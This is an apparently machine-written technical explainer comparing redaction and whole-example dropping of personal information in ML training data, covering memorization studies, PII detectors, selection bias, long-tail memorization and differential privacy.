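# Redacting or Dropping Sensitive Training Examples: How Each Changes the Trained Model

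## What redacting and dropping do to a training set

Machine-learning models learn from large collections of examples, which often contain details about real people. Hospital notes contain names and dates of birth, a web page may include somebody's phone number, and a chest X-ray may show the patient's name in one corner. Such details are usually called personally identifiable information (PII), or protected health information (PHI) when they come from medical records. A training example is one unit of the data, such as a sentence, a document, an image or a patient's record. The sensitive span is the part of the example that a model must not learn. The curator, who prepares the data, can redact the span, altering it and keeping the rest of the example, or drop the whole example. Either choice changes the data and therefore the trained model.

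### Why curators remove sensitive spans

Language models learn by predicting each token (a word or a fragment of one) from the text before it, and they can memorize passages as they learn. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) collected 483 email addresses, IP addresses and phone numbers from the Pile, a public training corpus, and confirmed each one by hand. They then prompted models trained on the Pile with up to 80 tokens of the text just before each item. The largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6% of the items exactly, while the smallest, with 160 million, reproduced 2.7%.

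An exact match does not prove memorization, because a capable model can sometimes produce the right string by guessing or copying. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) reports that models reproduce some passages from outside their training data about as often as passages from inside it, by copying text already in the prompt. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026), English prompts drew out slightly more correct email addresses, mostly at gmail.com, perhaps because the word "mail" in the prompt pushed the models towards "gmail". Running the same test on comparable text that the model never saw gives a baseline for such matches. The main experiment of Subramani and colleagues has no such baseline, so their 13.6% may include some lucky guesses.

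In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) further trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 378,035 family-practice notes that still contained identifiers. They then prompted it with details an appointment reminder might show, such as a patient's name and date of birth, the visit date, the provider and the practice location. In 95.9% of the notes it generated, at least one run of 30 or more tokens matched that patient's records word for word.

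They also tested whether the generated notes revealed six sensitive diagnoses, comparing patients in the training data with patients outside it, matched on age, sex and number of notes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV on patients in the training data. Averaged over the six diagnoses, the score was 0.22 higher for these patients than for the others, a gap naturally explained by memorization. The gap was zero when the prompt contained only public facts such as age and occupation. The study was close to a worst case, since every patient in the training data had at least one of the sensitive diagnoses. Word-for-word overlap also overstates the harm, because 36% of the copied tokens were template phrases.

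Some kinds of sensitive text leak more than others. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a narrower dataset) increased leakage of every type of personally identifiable information in synthetic data. In real-world data, names remained a risk, but dates and postal codes sometimes became harder to extract than from the original model.

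Curators also remove sensitive spans because they cannot recall a dataset once they have shared it. MIMIC-CXR is a public collection of 377,110 chest X-rays with their radiology reports, from a hospital in Boston. Its creators cleaned the file metadata, the text burned into the images and the reports, replacing protected health information (PHI) in the reports with underscores. *Enhancing diagnostic deep learning via self-supervised pretraining on large-scale, unlabeled non-medical images* describes a manual check of 2,238 reports that found eight tokens of PHI the software had missed. Removing direct identifiers does not make the patients anonymous. *Clinical Text Anonymization, its Influence on Downstream NLP Tasks* (Ben Cheikh Larbi, Burchardt and Roller, 2023) calls the removal of names, addresses and the like "de-identification" and reserves "anonymization" for an irreversible procedure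 after which no information can be linked to a specific person.

### The operations, on one note and one film

One example is an invented clinical note: "Anna Weber, seen 14 March by Dr. Hahn. Dry cough since starting lisinopril on 2 March. She asks to stop the drug." Another is a chest film with "WEBER, ANNA" printed in the upper left corner.

| Operation | The note | The film |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | "___, seen ___ by ___. Dry cough since starting lisinopril on ___. She asks to stop the drug." | A black box covers the name |
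| Typed placeholder | "PERSON, seen DATE by PERSON. Dry cough since starting lisinopril on DATE. She asks to stop the drug." | The box carries the word NAME |
| Blur | No real counterpart | The letters smear into a grey patch |
| Surrogate | "Julia Brandt, seen 9 May by Dr. Roth. Dry cough since starting lisinopril on 27 April. She asks to stop the drug." | An invented name replaces the real one |
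| Loss masking | Text unchanged, but training skips the names and dates as things to predict | Only for models that learn to generate the image |
| Drop | The note is gone | The film is gone |

In the original note, the cough began within twelve days of the patient starting a new drug. The mask and the typed placeholder remove that interval. The surrogate version keeps it, but only because the curator moved both dates by the same amount.

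Typed placeholders also give different people the same label. The patient and the doctor have both become PERSON, so in a longer note a model could no longer tell which of them did what. In *The Empirical Impact of Data Sanitization on Language Models*, Pal, Bhargava and colleagues (2024) expect this ambiguity to hurt models. Numbering the placeholders removes some of it. In *Data Anonymization for Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model Fine-Tuning on Call Transcripts*, Zhang, Paling and colleagues (2024) gave each masked item in a phone call its own number, so that the caller stays PERSON_NAME_1 throughout, and restarted the numbering with every call. A number that followed a person from call to call could help someone re-identify that person. Zhang and colleagues call using such persistent tokens pseudonymization, but the word more often means using surrogates, as it does below.

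Loss masking is the odd one out, because it leaves the text alone. A language model's training loss adds up a penalty for each token, and the penalty is larger the less probable the model thought that token was. Loss masking removes the sensitive tokens from the sum:

$$L = -\sum_j (1-m_j)\,\log p(t_j \mid t_1,\dots,t_{j-1})$$

where $t_j$ is the $j$-th token and $m_j$ is 1 inside a sensitive span and 0 elsewhere. The model still reads "Anna Weber" when it predicts the words that follow, but no training step rewards it for producing the name. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compare this with swapping the unwanted tokens for one special "hidden" token and skipping the loss there too. The swap removes the content completely, at the price of broken context. Loss masking keeps the context coherent, but the model may still form some internal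 representation of what it read.

In *Surprise Masking*, Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) use loss masking to keep a model from learning private values in code. They warn that loss masking gives no formal guarantee, since a model can still learn a span through its context or repeated exposure. Masking also doesn't help a curator who wants to publish the dataset, because the names are still in it.

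### Changed inputs or a reweighted population

Let $P(x,y)$ be the distribution of the data the finished model will be used on, where $x$ is an input, such as a note or a film, and $y$ is the label to predict, such as disease or no disease. A distribution shift is a difference between this distribution and that of the training data. Redacting and dropping each cause a different kind of shift.

Redaction replaces every $x$ with an altered version $r(x)$ but keeps all the examples and their labels, in their original proportions. The model is trained on $r(x)$ and then, in most applications, is applied to $x$. Ben Cheikh Larbi and colleagues train on altered notes and test on original ones because they expect hospitals to apply publicly trained models to their own unaltered records. A user can avoid this mismatch by redacting the inputs in the same way, but this loses whatever information the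 redacted spans held.

Dropping leaves each surviving example exactly as it was and changes how many there are of each sort. Let $k(x,y)$ be the probability that the curator keeps an example, and $\bar{k}$ its average over the population. The training data then follow

$$Q(x,y) = \frac{k(x,y)}{\bar{k}}\,P(x,y).$$

Suppose two clinics contribute equal numbers of notes, and the curator keeps 90% of clinic A's notes and 30% of clinic B's. Clinic A's share of the training set rises from 50% to 75%, even though the text of the remaining notes is unchanged.

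The harm from dropping examples depends on what determines $k$. If $k$ depends only on the input $x$, it cancels when computing the probability of each label given an input, so $Q(y\mid x)=P(y\mid x)$. Only the mix of inputs changes, which is known as covariate shift. The curator can correct for this by weighting each kept example by $1/k(x)$, unless $k$ is zero for some kind of input, in which case no examples of that kind remain to weight. If $k$ depends on the label even among similar inputs, dropping examples changes the relation between inputs and labels. For example, notes on sick patients might mention relatives by name more often than equally long notes on healthy ones. Dropping every note with a name would then remove a larger share of the notes on sick patients, and the model would underestimate the probability of disease for all patients.

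Research on missing data treats redaction formally. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) studies cases where the underlying population is the same in training and in use but different parts of the inputs are blank. Its motivating example is a hospital system whose records marked 40.5% of adults tested for COVID-19 as vaccinated, when the true figure for the region lay between 75.7% and 90.3%. The records did not distinguish a blank from a "no". If the hospital added a vaccination question to its intake form, the data would change even though patients' health had not.

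In their analysis, the result depends on whether the model can tell which parts of an input are missing. If it can, and the gaps arise at random or depend only on features that are always observed, then the best prediction for a given input and pattern of gaps is the same in training and in use. If it can't, this fails, sometimes badly. Suppose two measurements carry the same signal, but the first is nearly always blank in training and the second is nearly always blank in use. The best model for the training data relies on the second measurement, so in use it does no better than guessing the average.

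A black box on a film leaves a visible gap, while a corner repainted in the surrounding grey leaves an invisible one. Visibility helps less than the theorem suggests when the curator has boxed every name, because the training set then contains no films with a name showing and the model has to extrapolate to them. Visible gaps also have a drawback. *Prediction with Incomplete Data under Agnostic Mask Distribution Shift* (2023) points out that ordinary training can make a model depend on correlations between the features and the pattern of gaps, which may not hold elsewhere.

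### Deleting records and filling gaps

Statisticians have argued over a similar choice for decades. When a survey comes back with blanks, the analyst can delete the incomplete records, which is complete-case analysis and resembles dropping, or fill the gaps with plausible values, which is imputation and resembles redaction with surrogates. Which is safer depends on why the blanks are there. Hughes, Heron and colleagues (2019), in *Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses*, illustrate the three standard cases with a survey that asks teenagers about cannabis:

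- Missing completely at random: a printer fault left the question off some forms.
- Missing at random: weekly smokers answer less often, but only because they tend to come from poorer families, who miss more clinic visits, and the survey records family circumstances.
- Missing not at random: users skip the question for fear that their parents will find out, and nothing else in the data accounts for it.

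Hughes and colleagues show that deleting records can be safe outside the printer-fault case, contrary to a common belief. For most regression models, deletion gives unbiased results whenever the chance that a record is complete does not depend on the outcome, once the model has taken the other variables into account. This can hold even when an answer's value affects whether it is missing. This is the same condition as the one on $k$ above. Dropping examples does not bias the relation between input and label as long as, among similar inputs, the chance of being dropped does not depend on the label.

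Filling every gap in a dataset with the same constant can work for prediction, although textbooks rightly warn against it for estimating a quantity because it distorts the distribution of the data. Josse, Prost and colleagues (2019), in *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values*, prove that it works for prediction given enough data and a flexible enough learner, provided the gaps are uninformative and the same constant fills the gaps when the model is used. The learner can come to treat the constant as a sign that something is missing. A black box or a typed placeholder works the same way, but redaction tends to break the last condition because, unlike survey gaps, which keep occurring in new data, redaction gaps usually exist only in the training set.

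The analogy has another limit. An analyst imputes an unknown value as accurately as the data allow, but a curator already knows the real name and must replace it with a false one to remove it from the training set.

### A hypothetical set of 1,000 films

Suppose a hospital wants to train a model to detect a lung disease from 1,000 chest X-rays, one per patient. Half come from portable machines, which staff wheel to the beds of patients too ill to move, and half from fixed machines in the radiology department. The portable machines usually print the patient's name on the X-ray, and the fixed ones rarely do.

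| Machine | Films | With a printed name | Patients with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portable | 500 | 450 | 200 |
| Fixed | 500 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 250 |

Overall prevalence is 25%, with 40% among patients on portable machines and 10% among those on fixed ones. Within each machine type, films with and without a printed name are equally likely to show a diseased patient. The software in this example finds every name, though real detectors miss some. The curator can drop the 500 films that show a name, or keep all 1,000 and put a black box over each name.

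## Finding the sensitive spans and choosing the unit to remove

Unlike the software in the example with 1,000 films, real detectors miss some sensitive spans and flag some words that are not sensitive. The harm from each kind of error depends on whether the curator then redacts spans or drops whole examples.

### How detectors work

The simplest detectors are pattern rules, which match strings by their shape. For example, a rule can treat characters followed by an @ sign and a domain as an email address. Rules can also check neighbouring words. One rule in *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) replaces a date only after "DOB" or "Date of birth", so the employment years on a résumé are kept. Rules are fast and easy to inspect, but they cannot find a stranger's name, because names have no fixed shape.

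Named-entity models learn from labelled text which words are names, addresses and so on. They use the surrounding words to decide, for example, whether "Jordan" is a person or a country (Garza, Kotal and colleagues, *PRvL*, 2025). One such model is Privacy Filter, which OpenAI describes in *privacy designed with intelligence* (2025) as a tool for detecting and masking personal information in training data. In 2026, OpenAI released a model of that name for anyone to download.

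*Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that reads the text on both sides of each token and assigns probabilities to 33 labels. One label means "not sensitive". The other 32 combine eight types of span, such as a private person or a phone number, with four positions: beginning, inside, end, or single-token span. In the invented note, "Anna" should be labeled as the beginning of a person and "Weber" as the end. A decoder then picks the most probable sequence of labels that forms complete spans.

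Large language models can also act as detectors. The curator writes a prompt describing what counts as sensitive, the model lists the matching strings, and a program searches for them in the text. This handles unusual cases well but costs much more per document. Many tools mix methods. Presidio, an open-source toolkit from Microsoft, for example, combines rules with a named-entity model.

### How well current detectors do

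Recall is the share of sensitive spans that a detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are sensitive. Their harmonic mean, F1, is low when either one is low. *PIIBench* (2026) includes a finance model with a recall of 0.02 and a precision of 0.70, the highest of the systems compared. A curator who looked only at precision would choose this model, which leaves 98% of the sensitive spans in place.

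Yashwant and colleagues tested four designs on 100 synthetic résumés containing 900 sensitive values. Rules alone caught 800 and missed all 100 names of the applicants' references. Presidio and two hybrids that combined rules with a name model caught all 900. No design masked any of the 600 skills, employers and places that were meant to be kept. But the test was easy, because every design had the applicant's name in advance and searched for it. The name model only had to find the references, who shared five names. The team also had to write a list of exceptions, because the model mistook the "jack" in "pallet jack" for a person.

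Presidio does far worse on a broader test. In *REDACT*, Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) built a synthetic benchmark with 51 types of sensitive information in 25 languages and ran five detectors on 1,000 of its records. The most sensitive types include health, religion, criminal offences and dates of birth.

| Detector | Kind | F1 | Recall on the most sensitive items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | Rules and a named-entity model | 0.195 | 0.07 |
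| GLiNER | Named-entity model whose user names the types to find | 0.320 | 0.42 |
| Privacy Filter | Named-entity model with eight fixed types | 0.512 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | Large language model | 0.597 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Large language model | 0.636 | 0.77 |

Much of the gap comes from types of sensitive information that the smaller tools do not cover, so it is probably narrower for a curator who only needs to remove names and phone numbers. Language models newer than these two are already available.

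*REDACTIONBENCH* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) tests detectors on 200 documents, about half of them based on real forms, letters and reports. Its R-Score is the number of required spans that a detector covers, divided by the total number of required spans plus penalties for false alarms and sloppy boundaries. The best language models averaged 0.71, Privacy Filter 0.58 and the best GLiNER model 0.47. On the 48 documents that the team also gave to people, the best language model scored 0.81 and the pooled human answers 0.77.

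Part of the remaining error has no agreed solution. The people in that study redacted 89% of the spans that the benchmark treats as mandatory, but only 48% of those whose sensitivity depends on context. Some participants redacted nearly all of the context-dependent spans, and others redacted hardly any.

A detector's score also depends on what the benchmark's labels count as sensitive. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) relabelled a public benchmark. The original labels treat the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number, although nothing in the sentence mentions a passport. With the same predictions, the paper's detector found 92% of the social security numbers under the new labels and 24% under the old ones.

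The same problem affects the results in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, where Uppala (2026) ran Privacy Filter on 32 benchmarks. On synthetic medical text, its recall was 0.82 but its precision was only 0.32. De Bourcy and colleagues point out that this benchmark labels only details about the person who wrote the text, so a correctly detected name of anyone else counts as a false positive. The benchmark belongs to a collection that also includes legal questions. When de Bourcy and colleagues fine-tuned the model on a tenth of that collection's training examples, F1 rose from 0.55 to 0.96.

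Labelling some of the data at hand therefore helps a curator a lot. Uppala found that an older model outperformed Privacy Filter on English synthetic text after training on about 500 labelled examples. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries et al., 2023) reports that neither rules nor commercial software worked well enough on source code. In 2023, BigCode, an open project to build code-writing models, paid crowd workers to label 12,000 code samples and trained a detector that reached an F1 of 90%. It used the detector to mask names, email addresses, passwords and keys in the training data, and dropped whole repositories only when their owners asked.

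### What each error costs

If the detector misses the only sensitive span in an example, that span stays in the data under either method. When an example contains several, dropping is safer, because detecting any one of them removes the whole example. The note about Anna Weber has four sensitive spans, two names and two dates. If a detector finds 90% of spans and its misses are independent, redaction leaves at least one of the four in 34% of such notes ($1-0.9^4$), while dropping fails only when the detector misses all four, which happens in 1 of 10,000 such notes. Real detectors tend to miss spans together, for example when a whole note is in a language they handle badly, so the true advantage of dropping is smaller.

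False alarms do much more damage under dropping than under redaction. If a detector mistakes the drug lisinopril for a surname, redaction removes one important word from the note. A typed placeholder also puts the false label PERSON in its place, which can mislead a chat model fine-tuned on the text. If the note contains no real names, dropping discards all of it because of the same mistake. With one false alarm in every 1,000 tokens, redaction damages roughly 0.1% of the clean text, but dropping discards 18% of clean 200-token notes.

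False alarms can be very common in real data. *The Tragedy of Convenience* (2026) studied web pages behind links that companies send by text message. Its first automatic pass used a language model, which flagged 1,958 data files as containing personal information. Human reviewers confirmed 148 of them. Most of the other 1,810 contained public information, such as a company's contact details, which the prompt had told the model to ignore. Dropping every flagged file would have removed about twelve clean files for each sensitive one.

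### The size of the unit

The curator also has to decide how much text counts as one example. Suppose that each token begins a sensitive span with probability $p$, independently of all the others. A unit of $n$ tokens then contains no sensitive span with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the share of affected units is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

In one corpus of Swedish clinical notes, $p$ is about 1.57%. The formula gives these shares:

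| Unit | Tokens | Share of units affected |
|---|---|---|
| Short sentence | 10 | 15% |
| Paragraph | 50 | 55% |
| Note | 200 | 96% |
| Ten notes on one patient | 2,000 | Almost 100% |

Dropping removes the share shown in the last column. Redaction removes the same amount of text for every unit, about 3% if the average span is two tokens long.

The independence assumption makes these figures too high, because sensitive spans cluster. A letterhead, for example, puts a name, an address and a phone number side by side, so all three fall in the same unit. If spans always came in tight groups of three, only 0.52% of tokens would begin a group, and the formula would give about 5% of sentences and 65% of notes affected.

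Even when sensitive spans cluster, the share of examples that contain them can be much larger than their share of the text. In the Russian test set of *GLiNER Guard* (2026), 79% of the examples contain personal information, but the sensitive spans make up only 19.6% of the characters. The people who built the set chose this mix, so these figures illustrate the gap but don't estimate its usual size. Some kinds of document always contain sensitive spans. Each résumé in the test by Yashwant and colleagues has nine scored values, so dropping every résumé that contains a sensitive span would leave no training data.

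Removing smaller units loses less text but breaks up the context. Dropping every sentence with a name or date from the note about Anna Weber leaves only "She asks to stop the drug." Smaller units also weaken the protection against missed spans. Detecting any one span is enough to remove a whole note, but removing a single sentence requires detecting a span in that sentence. The sentence about the cough contains only one, a date, so with 90% recall it survives in one note out of ten.

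### Whose names stay in the data

Detectors miss some names more often than others. De Bourcy and colleagues warn that Privacy Filter may miss uncommon names, initials and regional naming conventions, and that it is more likely to miss names that were rare in its training data. They do not measure miss rates by demographic group, but several tests compare languages, which gives partial evidence.

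In a test covering all kinds of identifiers, de Bourcy and colleagues put a clue to the type of information just before each sensitive value, and recall was 96% in English and between 72% and 82% in eleven other languages. Hsu and Berlin's detector found every English card, tax and social security number on which both sets of labels agree, but only 65% of those in Hindi and Telugu. Uppala tested a model on person names alone, in encyclopedic text, and measured an F1 of 0.40 in English, 0.20 in Swedish, 0.05 in Italian and 0.03 in Ukrainian. Scores were probably low overall partly because the model counts only private people's names as sensitive, while encyclopedias mostly name public figures. That does not obviously explain why English scored so much higher than Ukrainian.

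To test whether a detector misses Nigerian surnames in English notes more often than English ones, a curator can insert names common in different groups into the same set of notes and compare recall. Comparing languages does not answer this question. Yashwant and colleagues deliberately included surnames such as Okafor, Haddad and Kowalczyk, but these belonged to the applicants, whose names the software already knew.

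Unequal recall between groups has different effects under redaction than under dropping. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 notes from each of two groups, and half of each group's notes contain one name and no other sensitive span. The detector finds 95% of the names in group A and 80% in group B.

| | Redact | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Notes kept, group A | 1,000 | 525 |
| Notes kept, group B | 1,000 | 600 |
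| Names left, group A | 25 | 25 |
| Names left, group B | 100 | 100 |
| Share of kept notes with a name | 6% | 11% |

Whether the notes are redacted or dropped, four fifths of the people whose names remain are in group B, so the privacy risk falls mainly on that group. Dropping also raises group B's share of the notes from 50% to 53%. The remaining names make up a larger share of the data after dropping, because it removes many notes in which the detector worked correctly.

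### Setting the threshold

A detector typically gives each candidate span a score and flags it when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold raises recall and produces more false alarms. Suppose the score is a reliable probability $q$ that the span is sensitive. Leaving the span in place then has an expected cost of $qC$, where $C$ is the harm from one leaked span. Removing it costs $v$, the value of the text that disappears. Removal is worthwhile when

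$$q > \frac{v}{C}.$$

Suppose the curator considers one leaked name as bad as losing 1,000 words of useful text. Redacting a two-word candidate is then worthwhile when $q$ is above 0.2%, while dropping a 200-word note with one candidate is worthwhile only when $q$ is above 20%. For a note with several candidates, the curator can add up their probabilities and compare the sum with 20%.

Few detectors have scores that are reliable at 0.2%, so it is safer to choose the threshold by counting errors on a labelled sample of the curator's own data. For dropping, the relevant error rate is the share of whole examples that the detector wrongly flags. Hsu and Berlin measure this on 100,000 real chatbot conversations and choose, for each type of identifier, the lowest threshold at which the detector wrongly flags no more than 0.1% of conversations. Their detector covers 12 types, so a curator who dropped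 every flagged conversation would lose at most 1.2% of them to false alarms. These thresholds reduce recall on the harder types. The detector flagged 99.9% of the benchmark examples with an email address but only 85% of those with a tax number.

For redaction, the curator should count wrongly altered tokens and can tolerate many more of them than when dropping examples. Masking 1% of clean tokens by mistake leaves 99% of the text intact, while dropping every note with a false alarm at the same rate would discard 87% of clean 200-token notes. Privacy Filter has settings that adjust the trade-off between precision and recall. Uppala found that the defaults favour recall on most kinds of personal data, with precision between 0.31 and 0.54. The defaults suit redaction, but a curator who plans to drop examples should first adjust them to flag fewer clean tokens.

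One threshold can give very different recall for different groups, so the labelled sample needs enough names from each group to measure recall for each one. Where recall is too low, the curator can lower the threshold for that language or kind of document, or train the detector on more examples from it.

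## What dropping whole examples removes besides the sensitive content

Sensitive spans are common in some kinds of records and rare in others. Dropping every example that contains one therefore removes a disproportionate share of the data from certain record types and about certain groups of people and topics, even if the detector makes no mistakes.

### The 1,000 films after dropping

In the hypothetical set of chest X-rays, 450 of the 500 portable films and 50 of the 500 fixed films show a printed name. The curator drops all 500 films that show a name.

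| Machine | Films before | Films after | Diseased patients before | Diseased patients after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portable | 500 | 50 | 200 | 20 |
| Fixed | 500 | 450 | 50 | 45 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 250 | 65 |

Portable films fall from 50% to 10% of the set, and disease prevalence falls from 25% to 13%. The curator wanted to remove names, but dropping whole films also removed 74% of the films of diseased patients and 42% of the films of patients without the disease.

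The probability $k$ of keeping a film depends only on the machine, so the disease rate within each machine type is the same as before, 40% for portable films and 10% for fixed ones. If a model can recognize the machine type from the image, it can still learn the right probability of disease for each type, but it has to learn what the disease looks like on portable films from 20 examples instead of 200.

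If the model cannot recognize the machine type, its predicted probabilities of disease are too low. For example, a film might give no clue to the machine and show findings that imply a 50% chance of disease among all the hospital's patients. Dropping examples lowered the overall odds of disease from 25:75 to 13:87, so a model trained on the remaining films would estimate the chance at about 31%.

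The hospital might not notice if it also takes its test films from the remaining 500, because only a tenth of those come from portable machines. A model with 95% accuracy on fixed films and 70% on portable ones would score 92.5% on that test but 82.5% on the hospital's actual patients.

### What filters remove from web data

Most of the evidence from real datasets concerns filters for offensive or low-quality content, not personal information. Both kinds of filter work the same way, in that a rule or classifier flags an example and the curator drops it.

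C4 is a corpus of English web pages that Google's researchers used to train the T5 language models. Its creators dropped every page that contained any word from a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep such words out of a search engine's autocompletions. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the corpus without this step and compared the two versions in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. The word list removed about 30 million of 395 million documents, or 8%, but 21% of the tokens, because the dropped documents averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430.

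Longer documents are more likely to contain a word on a blocklist, just as longer notes are more likely to contain a name. If complicated cases produce longer notes, dropping every note that contains a name removes a larger share of the complicated cases than of the simple ones.

Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the dropped documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Other clusters dealt with science, medicine, law and politics. Documents with words for sexual orientation were more likely to be dropped than documents with any of the other identity terms they checked. In a sample they read by hand, 22% of the dropped documents that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

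The team also used a statistical model to assign each document to a dialect. The word list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. The dialect model was trained on tweets, so its labels for web pages are rough. The word list explains only part of the imbalance. African American English made up 0.07% of the final corpus, and the removal rates imply that it made up only about 0.11% before filtering.

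Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, compared seven filters on the same five samples of about 103,000 English web documents each. They found the names of people in the documents and looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database. Their "post-colonial" group includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. Each filter removed some of the roughly 128,000 mentions of people per sample, and the table gives the percentage removed by four of the seven.

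| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for C4 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Perspective, a toxicity classifier | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
| Similarity to pages that Reddit users recommended | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filters for harmful content systematically reduce the representation of women. Their figures support this for the word list, which removed mentions of women almost twice as often as mentions of men, but the Perspective filter made hardly any difference. Women's share of all mentions changed little, falling from 21.5% to about 21.2% after the word list and rising to about 24.7% after the second similarity filter. Some occupations lost much more than others. Among Western women, the word lists and toxicity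 classifiers most often removed mentions of pornographic actors, though that occupation is not among the five most common in the unfiltered text. The study covers only people with an entry in Wikidata, and neither it nor the C4 audit trained a model on the filtered text.

Before training the image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022, OpenAI used classifiers to remove violent and sexual images from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. It set the thresholds to catch nearly all such images, and so lost about 5% of the dataset, mostly harmless images. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, filtering made the word "woman" 14% less frequent in the captions and "man" 6% less frequent.

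OpenAI compared two smaller image generators with identical settings, one trained on all the images and one on the filtered set. For the prompt "a ceo", the generator trained on all the images produced more men than women, while the one trained on the filtered set produced almost only men. OpenAI suggests this may be because the original images showed women in sexualized contexts more often than men, and because the classifiers used for filtering were biased, as name detectors can be.

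### Patients who refuse to share their records

If patients' refusal to share their records is linked to their health, the remaining records misrepresent the patient population, which is known as consent bias. Suppose that 100 of a clinic's 1,000 patients have a stigmatized illness, and that 60% of them agree to share their records, compared with 90% of the other patients. The dataset then contains 60 patients with the illness and 810 without it, so the illness has a prevalence of 6.9% in the dataset, compared with 10% in the clinic.

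The bias could also run the other way, if seriously ill patients were more eager than others to support research. The clinic cannot check the dropped records to find out, because it has no permission to use them for this purpose. If it is allowed to publish totals for all its patients, it can compare their age, sex and diagnoses with those of the patients who agreed. This comparison can show differences in these characteristics, but not whether the patients who refused had, for example, milder or more severe forms of the same disease.

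### Why rare examples matter most

Many datasets have a long tail, with a few common kinds of example and a great many rare ones. Photographs of birds, for instance, include hundreds of species from different angles and in different light. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that models must memorize rare examples to be as accurate as possible. His definition of memorization concerns labels, not word-for-word copying. For a training algorithm $A$, a dataset $S$ and example $i$,

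$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\sim A(S\setminus i)}[h(x_i)=y_i],$$

where $h$ is the trained model and $S\setminus i$ is the dataset without example $i$. The value is high when the model gets the example right only if it was in the training data.

Suppose a dataset of $n$ examples contains exactly one example of some kind. It may come from a group that makes up about $1/n$ of the population, in which case learning its label helps the model with the rest of that group. Or it may be a freak that will almost never occur again. A single example does not reveal which of these is true, so the best strategy is to learn the labels of both. Feldman proves that a model's expected error is at least

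$$\mathrm{opt}+\tau_1\cdot \mathbb{E}[\text{number of one-off examples the model gets wrong}],$$

where $\mathrm{opt}$ is the lowest achievable error and $\tau_1$ depends on how long the tail is. For a typical long-tailed distribution with 50,000 examples, each such mistake adds at least $0.47/n$ to the error. About 17% of the examples are one-offs, and a model that does not learn them ends up about 7 percentage points worse than the best possible error of 15%.

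The theorem covers any algorithm, including one that drops the sensitive examples and trains on the rest. It therefore gives the same increase in error for every dropped one-off whose label the model cannot predict from other examples. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, a 2025 survey, says it is unclear how far theoretical settings of this kind carry over to typical datasets.

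Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory on real images in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They trained 2,000 models on random 70% subsets of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and estimated how much each photograph affected the predictions. About 32% of the training images had a memorization value of at least 0.3. Dropping them lowered accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 for dropping the same number of random images.

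The gap is modest, partly because some of the memorized images are mislabelled, but the harm is concentrated in particular cases. For 1,462 test images (2.9% of the test set), at least one memorized training image substantially raised the chance of a correct prediction, and for 1,298 of these, only one did. Dropping that image would make the model noticeably worse on the matching test image but barely change its overall score.

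Dropping can also remove every example of a rare kind. In the film example, the curator drops 90% of portable films and 10% of fixed ones. If a rare finding appears on five portable films, and names are independent of the finding, the chance that none of the five remains is 59% ($0.9^5$). For five fixed films, it is 1 in 100,000.

### Differential privacy as partial dropping

Instead of dropping some examples completely, a curator can limit the influence of every example. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee of this kind. A training algorithm $M$ has $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differential privacy if, for any two datasets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one example and any set $O$ of possible trained models,

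$$\Pr[M(S)\in O]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(S')\in O]+\delta.$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure. The definition also limits label memorization. Ignoring $\delta$, if a model trained without an example would classify it correctly 10% of the time, a model trained with it can do so at most 11% of the time when $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 27% when $\varepsilon=1$. At $\varepsilon=3$ the limit is about 96%, which allows almost complete memorization. At $\varepsilon=0$ no example has any influence, as if the curator had dropped the entire dataset.

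The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). At each training step, it calculates a gradient for each example, the change to the model that would best reduce the error on that example. It shortens (or "clips") any gradient longer than a fixed limit, sums the gradients, and adds random noise.

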